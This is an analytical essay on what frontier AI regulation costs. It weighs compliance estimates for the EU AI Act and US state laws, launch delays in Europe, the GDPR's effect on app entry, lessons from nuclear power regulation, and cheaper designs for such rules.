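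A developer covered by the rules needs staff to run evaluations, lawyers to write the safety framework and outside experts to check the results. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates these costs for general-purpose models under the European Parliament's draft, the strictest text under negotiation at the time. Its totals, given below, assume that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months at San Francisco salaries, and a second outside evaluation after failing the first.

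| Training compute | Investment in the model | Internal tests | Outside tests | Documents and quality management | Total | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.36 million | €0.10 million | €0.36 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.48 million | €0.14 million | €0.36 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €0.64 million | €0.41 million | €0.36 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

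The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and its shares look small because it divided by a total that includes the full price of the chips, which a developer can use again for later models. The European Commission cites an estimate that training a model at the 10^25 threshold costs tens of millions of euros. At €50 million, the same €1 million would be 2 per cent. The Future Society also left out the cost of fixing any problems the tests reveal.

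*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) loosely estimates that a basic outside audit lasting weeks or a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper one $1 million or more. Audits with continuous access to the company could cost several million dollars a year.

Much larger percentages circulate for the AI Act as a whole. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats estimates of up to €400,000 per system, or 17 per cent of development costs. The 17 per cent comes from a 2021 study of high-risk systems, done for the Commission before lawmakers added any duties for general-purpose models, so it is not an estimate of costs for frontier developers.

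The best-known estimate for the American state laws comes from an opponent, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used leading language models to estimate from the text of the RAISE bill how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $100 an hour, roughly what Californian officials assume for a lawyer, the first year would cost $110,000 to $280,000. The bill still required audits at that stage.

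These hours are a language model's guess rather than a measurement, and they seem too few to cover a serious testing programme. Official estimates are not much more reliable. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that frontier developers report to it every quarter and estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Trade associations called the figure far too low. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, cites a review by Congress's auditors of 200 such estimates, which found one that was up to $270 million too low and another that was more than 12 million hours too high.

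A rule's total cost depends more on how many companies it covers than on the hours each one spends. Rinehart cites an official study of California's new privacy rules, which require companies to assess risks and let people opt out of automated decisions. The study assumed at most 480 hours of work per company in the first year, but estimated a total cost of about $1 billion because the rules could cover up to 52,326 businesses. The frontier laws cover perhaps a dozen companies.

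Some companies already do part of the work the rules would require. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compares the third draft of the European Code with the published commitments of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which already had safety frameworks and published reports on their models. For them, the law's extra cost is the cost of whatever it requires beyond their current practices.

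### If frontier rules cost as much as REACH

Registration under REACH cost about 0.05 per cent of the chemical industry's sales, according to ChemSec. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the same share would be about $25 million a year. That would cover the compliance costs of more than ten of the largest models in the table above, so by either method the cost is small for a company of that size.

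The analogy may mislead, though, because neither cost really depends on sales. Chemical companies pay for each substance and AI developers for each model, so a developer whose revenue doubles doesn't have twice as much to test. Most of the REACH money also went on catching up with old chemicals, a one-time task, while AI developers must test new models every few months. Toxicologists had standard tests with known prices, but nobody has settled what a sufficient test of a frontier model includes, and the price will probably rise as models become harder to evaluate.

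The 0.05 per cent figure is also an average across companies, and a small AI developer would pay a far larger share of its revenue.

### Products that reached Europe late

When a product launches late, users go without whatever it would have given them beyond the best one they already had. The broadest evidence on delays comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group. It covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of them in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK.

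The researchers found 68 such cases and used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each. They tentatively attributed 56 to regulation and nine to other factors, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The main barrier appeared to be data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but its duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

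*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) quotes John Lidiard, one of the study's researchers, who names the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since 2018, as the main cause of the slower rollout. He wants policymakers to consider late access to LLMs when they design AI rules.

Well-known launches fit the pattern. The cases below come from TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, the Washington think tank CEPA, and ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). The Digital Markets Act is a competition law that makes the largest platforms give rivals access on equal terms.

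| Product | What happened in the EU | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | Postponed in 2023 | GDPR |
| Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram | Arrived 18 months after the US launch | Mainly GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence | Held back until spring 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
| Meta's Llama 4 models | Left out of the April 2025 release | European regulation in general |
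| Siri AI on iPhone and iPad | Left out of the launch announced in June 2026 | Digital Markets Act |

Companies and regulators rarely agree about who caused a delay. When Apple delayed Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU, it said the Digital Markets Act would force it to give any rival assistant direct access to users' data, and that the Commission had rejected its plan for a gradual rollout over 18 months. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that Apple had only asked for an 18-month exemption and that "absolutely nothing in the DMA" stopped it from launching. Europeans would still get Siri AI on Macs, according to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, so the obstacle was Apple's control over its phones and tablets, not the model's safety.

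CEPA reports that many European policymakers suspect American companies of slowing launches to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent. Companies gain from blaming laws they dislike, and GovAI's classification of causes relies partly on their public statements.

The comparison with Britain is more informative, because its privacy law is almost the same as the EU's. In *AI at Risk in the EU*, Arnal blames the delays on how the EU applies the GDPR, because national authorities contradict one another, while the British regulator quickly decided that Meta could train its model on its own users' data. GovAI's researchers also attribute the EU's higher rate of delay to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance. If these explanations are right, Europe could have avoided some delays without weakening the law.

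A survey cited by FII Institute (2026), a Saudi-based foundation, suggests far more disruption than GovAI's count. It covered more than 1,000 technology firms, but FII Institute doesn't name who ran it. Nearly 60 per cent of EU and UK developers reported launch delays, and a third had removed features to comply. These figures are compatible with GovAI's 11 per cent, because a developer can answer yes after a single late launch among many, and the survey seems to include the firms' own products.

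The most serious case in GovAI's data is probably Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Europeans had to wait 71 days to use it in a web browser, when it ranked as the most capable model in the world. Developers could build it into their own software from the first day, and everyone else could use its competitors, so the loss was the difference between the best model and the next best. But a model may lead for only a few months, and a 71-day delay takes up much of that time.

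Delays have become rarer. GovAI found no late European launches among models publicly released in the first five months of 2026. Its researchers think that American national security policy, including the export controls of June 2026, may now be the greater barrier.

The AI Act's safety duties need not add much delay, since a developer can test a model while finishing it and doesn't need the Commission's approval to release it. They would cause delay if qualified outside evaluators were scarce, or if developers held models back because they couldn't tell what the AI Office would accept. The GDPR cases suggest that the second risk is real.

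### The apps that nobody launched

Rules can also prevent products and companies from ever existing, and these losses tend to go unnoticed. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), the best-known attempt to measure this effect, tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019, a period that includes the start of the GDPR in May 2018.

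In "GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps," Rebecca Janssen and three other economists found that about a third of the apps on the Google Play store left around the time the GDPR took effect in 2018, and that the number of new apps fell by about half in the following quarters. The departures alone might not matter much, because many of those apps had few users. The drop in new apps is more worrying. If developers could predict which apps would succeed, they would have given up only on the bad ones. The economists argue that success is hard to predict, so some of the apps that were never released would have become popular.

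To put a value on this, they modeled how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, then compared the long-run market with and without the GDPR. In the model, the law reduced both total app use and consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, by about a third.

The study has no obvious comparison group of developers unaffected by the GDPR, because apps in Google's store sell all over the world. Google was also tightening its own rules for apps during those years, which may explain some of the departures. The estimated loss of a third depends on the economic model as well as the data, including its assumption about how unpredictable success is. The economists also say they did not value the privacy that people gained, so their figure measures the law's cost rather than its overall value.

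Other research found that the GDPR helped large firms at first. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* that a week after the law took effect, websites used 15 per cent fewer outside companies for advertising, statistics and similar services. The market for these services had also become 17 per cent more concentrated, largely to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The change had faded by the end of 2018.

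Frontier rules should affect entry much less than the GDPR did. An app can cost a few thousand euros to make, so legal fees may determine whether a developer builds it. Training a model at the European threshold costs tens of millions. The main obstacle for a newcomer is the price of computing power, and another €1 million for compliance will rarely change the decision to enter. The GDPR also applied to nearly everyone who handled personal data, while the state laws reserve most of their duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

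The rules could still hurt small firms in other ways. The cost of compliance is nearly fixed per model, so by The Future Society's figures it takes up a share of a €61 million model's cost 19 times as large as for a €2 billion model. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that smaller firms that cross a fixed compute threshold may be unable to comply. Firms that build on other companies' models also lose out if a developer withholds a model from Europe.

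Rajan's column for Chicago Booth adds a political reason to worry about timing. When a government regulates early, the new industry is too small to have much influence, and established firms that feel threatened push for heavy rules. When it regulates late, the new industry has grown rich enough to weaken the rules. In frontier AI, the established firms and the new industry are largely the same companies, so an early rule could be too weak to protect the public and still be too costly for smaller rivals.

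### Did regulation make nuclear power uneconomic?

A rule can outlast its reasons because repealing it takes effort. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that regulation is harder to reverse than people expect. One of their examples is a 1992 American law on home recording, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. Another is nuclear power. They write that excessive regulation arguably kept it from becoming cheap, and that air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people whom more reactors would have saved.

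The physicist Bernard Cohen made the classic case for this view in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990). He calculated that tighter regulation had quadrupled the cost of an American reactor, not counting inflation. Between the early and late 1970s, he wrote, new requirements raised the amount of steel in a plant by 41 per cent and the length of its pipes by 50 per cent. Regulators often changed the requirements during construction, so workers had to redo finished work while the owner paid interest on its loans.

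Critics also blame the American principle that radiation exposure must be "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is already below the legal limit. What is reasonable depends partly on cost, so regulators can demand another precaution whenever reactors become cheaper to run. These critics argue that the industry can therefore never keep its savings.

Other evidence suggests that regulation explains only part of the rise in nuclear construction costs. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues analysed five decades of American data in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020). More than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Workers at recent plants were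 up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. But regulation also contributes to soft costs, because some supervisors are needed for the inspections and records that the rules require.

Demand for reactors had also weakened, because growth in electricity use slowed after the 1973 oil crisis and interest rates rose, which hurt nuclear power because most of a plant's costs come before it earns anything. American utilities ordered no reactors between the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and the 2000s, but orders had nearly stopped before the accident, and utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974.

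*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose steeply in the United States, rose more gently in most of the other countries, and fell in South Korea. South Korea also regulates its reactors, but it repeatedly built similar designs under fairly stable requirements. Safety rules in themselves are therefore unlikely to make reactors uneconomic. The American cost increases are better explained by changing the rules during construction, for plants that all differed from one another.

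If regulation was only partly to blame, Winter and Bullock's estimate of lives lost overstates the deaths it caused, though even a modest share could mean many deaths. Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated that the nuclear reactors that were built had prevented 1.84 million deaths from air pollution by 2009.

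The rules were hard to change. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its radiation standards, which dated from the 1970s, and to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Europe took ten years to relax its rules on gene-edited plants. Rules that are too weak can last as well. Europe has shelved a revision of REACH, its chemicals law, that would have tightened some requirements.

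Frontier rules carry less of this risk than reactor rules in one respect, because they mostly require developers to assess their models rather than prescribing how to build them. The AI Act requires state-of-the-art evaluation, a standard that changes without a new law. The compute thresholds are more likely to become outdated. Changing a rule during a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars would come closest to repeating the American mistake with reactors.

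### Against the cost of a missed harm

Three Mile Island also shows that accidents are expensive for the industry that causes them. The accident killed nobody directly, but it destroyed a reactor that had entered service only three months earlier, and the clean-up cost about $1 billion. It also led to many new requirements. Winter and Bullock fear that an unprepared government may similarly impose harsh, badly designed rules on AI all of a sudden. Moderate rules that prevent an early disaster could therefore save developers money.

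The table gives a rough estimate of how much the rules would have to reduce the yearly chance of a catastrophe to break even. It assumes that ten developers each spend $25 million a year on compliance, the figure from the REACH analogy, or $250 million in total. It also assumes that a one-month delay to their models each year would cost users $10 billion in forgone benefits, which is an invented number.

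| Loss from the catastrophe | Compliance only | Compliance and a one-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 25 percentage points | Never breaks even |
| $100 billion | 0.25 points | About 10 points |
| $10 trillion | 0.0025 points | About 0.1 points |

The first row is the damage threshold for a catastrophe in the American state laws, and no rule could plausibly reduce the risk enough to justify its cost by preventing disasters of that size alone. The last row is somewhat less than the $13.8 trillion in lost output that the International Monetary Fund expected from Covid-19. For a disaster the size of the last row, compliance is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly risk by 1 in 40,000. A monthlong delay would have to lower it by about 1 in 1,000, which is a much stronger claim.

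On these numbers, a month's delay costs 40 times as much as all the paperwork. People who argue about the burden of safety frameworks are therefore arguing about the smaller cost, and the case for or against holding models back needs much better evidence.

Nobody knows how much the existing rules reduce the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that it is too early to assess their effect on companies' practices or on actual harm. Anything a company would have done without the rules counts as neither a cost nor a benefit of them.

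### Rules that cost less

A revenue threshold protects small firms from a compliance cost that hardly varies with company size. At about €1.4 million per model, compliance would take roughly a third of 1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but about a third for one earning $5 million. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, New York's law defines "large frontier developers" by revenue to aim its duties at the largest companies.

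Revenue is a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. A company like that could train a dangerous model and still fall below the revenue threshold. California limits this problem by requiring every frontier developer to report critical incidents, whatever its revenue. This duty costs almost nothing until something goes wrong, so it doesn't need a revenue test.

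Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, since developers now update their models almost weekly. He proposes that government-licensed private bodies certify developers that volunteer. In return, the developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Certifiers would compete on price, which should keep costs down but also tempts them to be lenient. Ball includes safeguards against leniency, but victims of misuse would still be unable to sue a developer that could pay damages.

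Legislators can also phase in the duties, as Illinois did with its audits. A draft of California's law delayed audits until 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Without such a delay, a few auditors could charge high prices. But an audit duty that begins in 2030 would miss every model released before then. Legislators can shorten the wait by starting with lighter checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends its cheapest level of audit as a minimum for all frontier developers, with the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

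A review date helps with outdated rules only if the review leads to action. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, California's technology department may advise legislators under SB 53 on redefining which companies the law covers. But legislators may ignore that advice. A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, is stronger, but an unrelated political dispute could block the renewal of a useful rule. It would make sense to let the compute thresholds and detailed testing requirements expire, since they become outdated fastest, and to make the duty to report incidents permanent.

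Governments can also save developers from doing the same work twice. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes changes that let a developer meet both states' laws with largely the same documents. The European Commission could accept those documents where they cover the same risks and ask only for what is missing, such as an assessment of manipulation.

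Early guidance is the cheapest way to reduce delay. Britain had fewer late launches than the EU under nearly the same privacy law, and its regulator had told companies sooner what it would accept. The AI Office could do the same by publishing examples of adequate evaluations before developers need them. Its specialists would have to write them, and it has only a few dozen, so Europe may have to spend more on the office to reduce what the rules cost everyone else.
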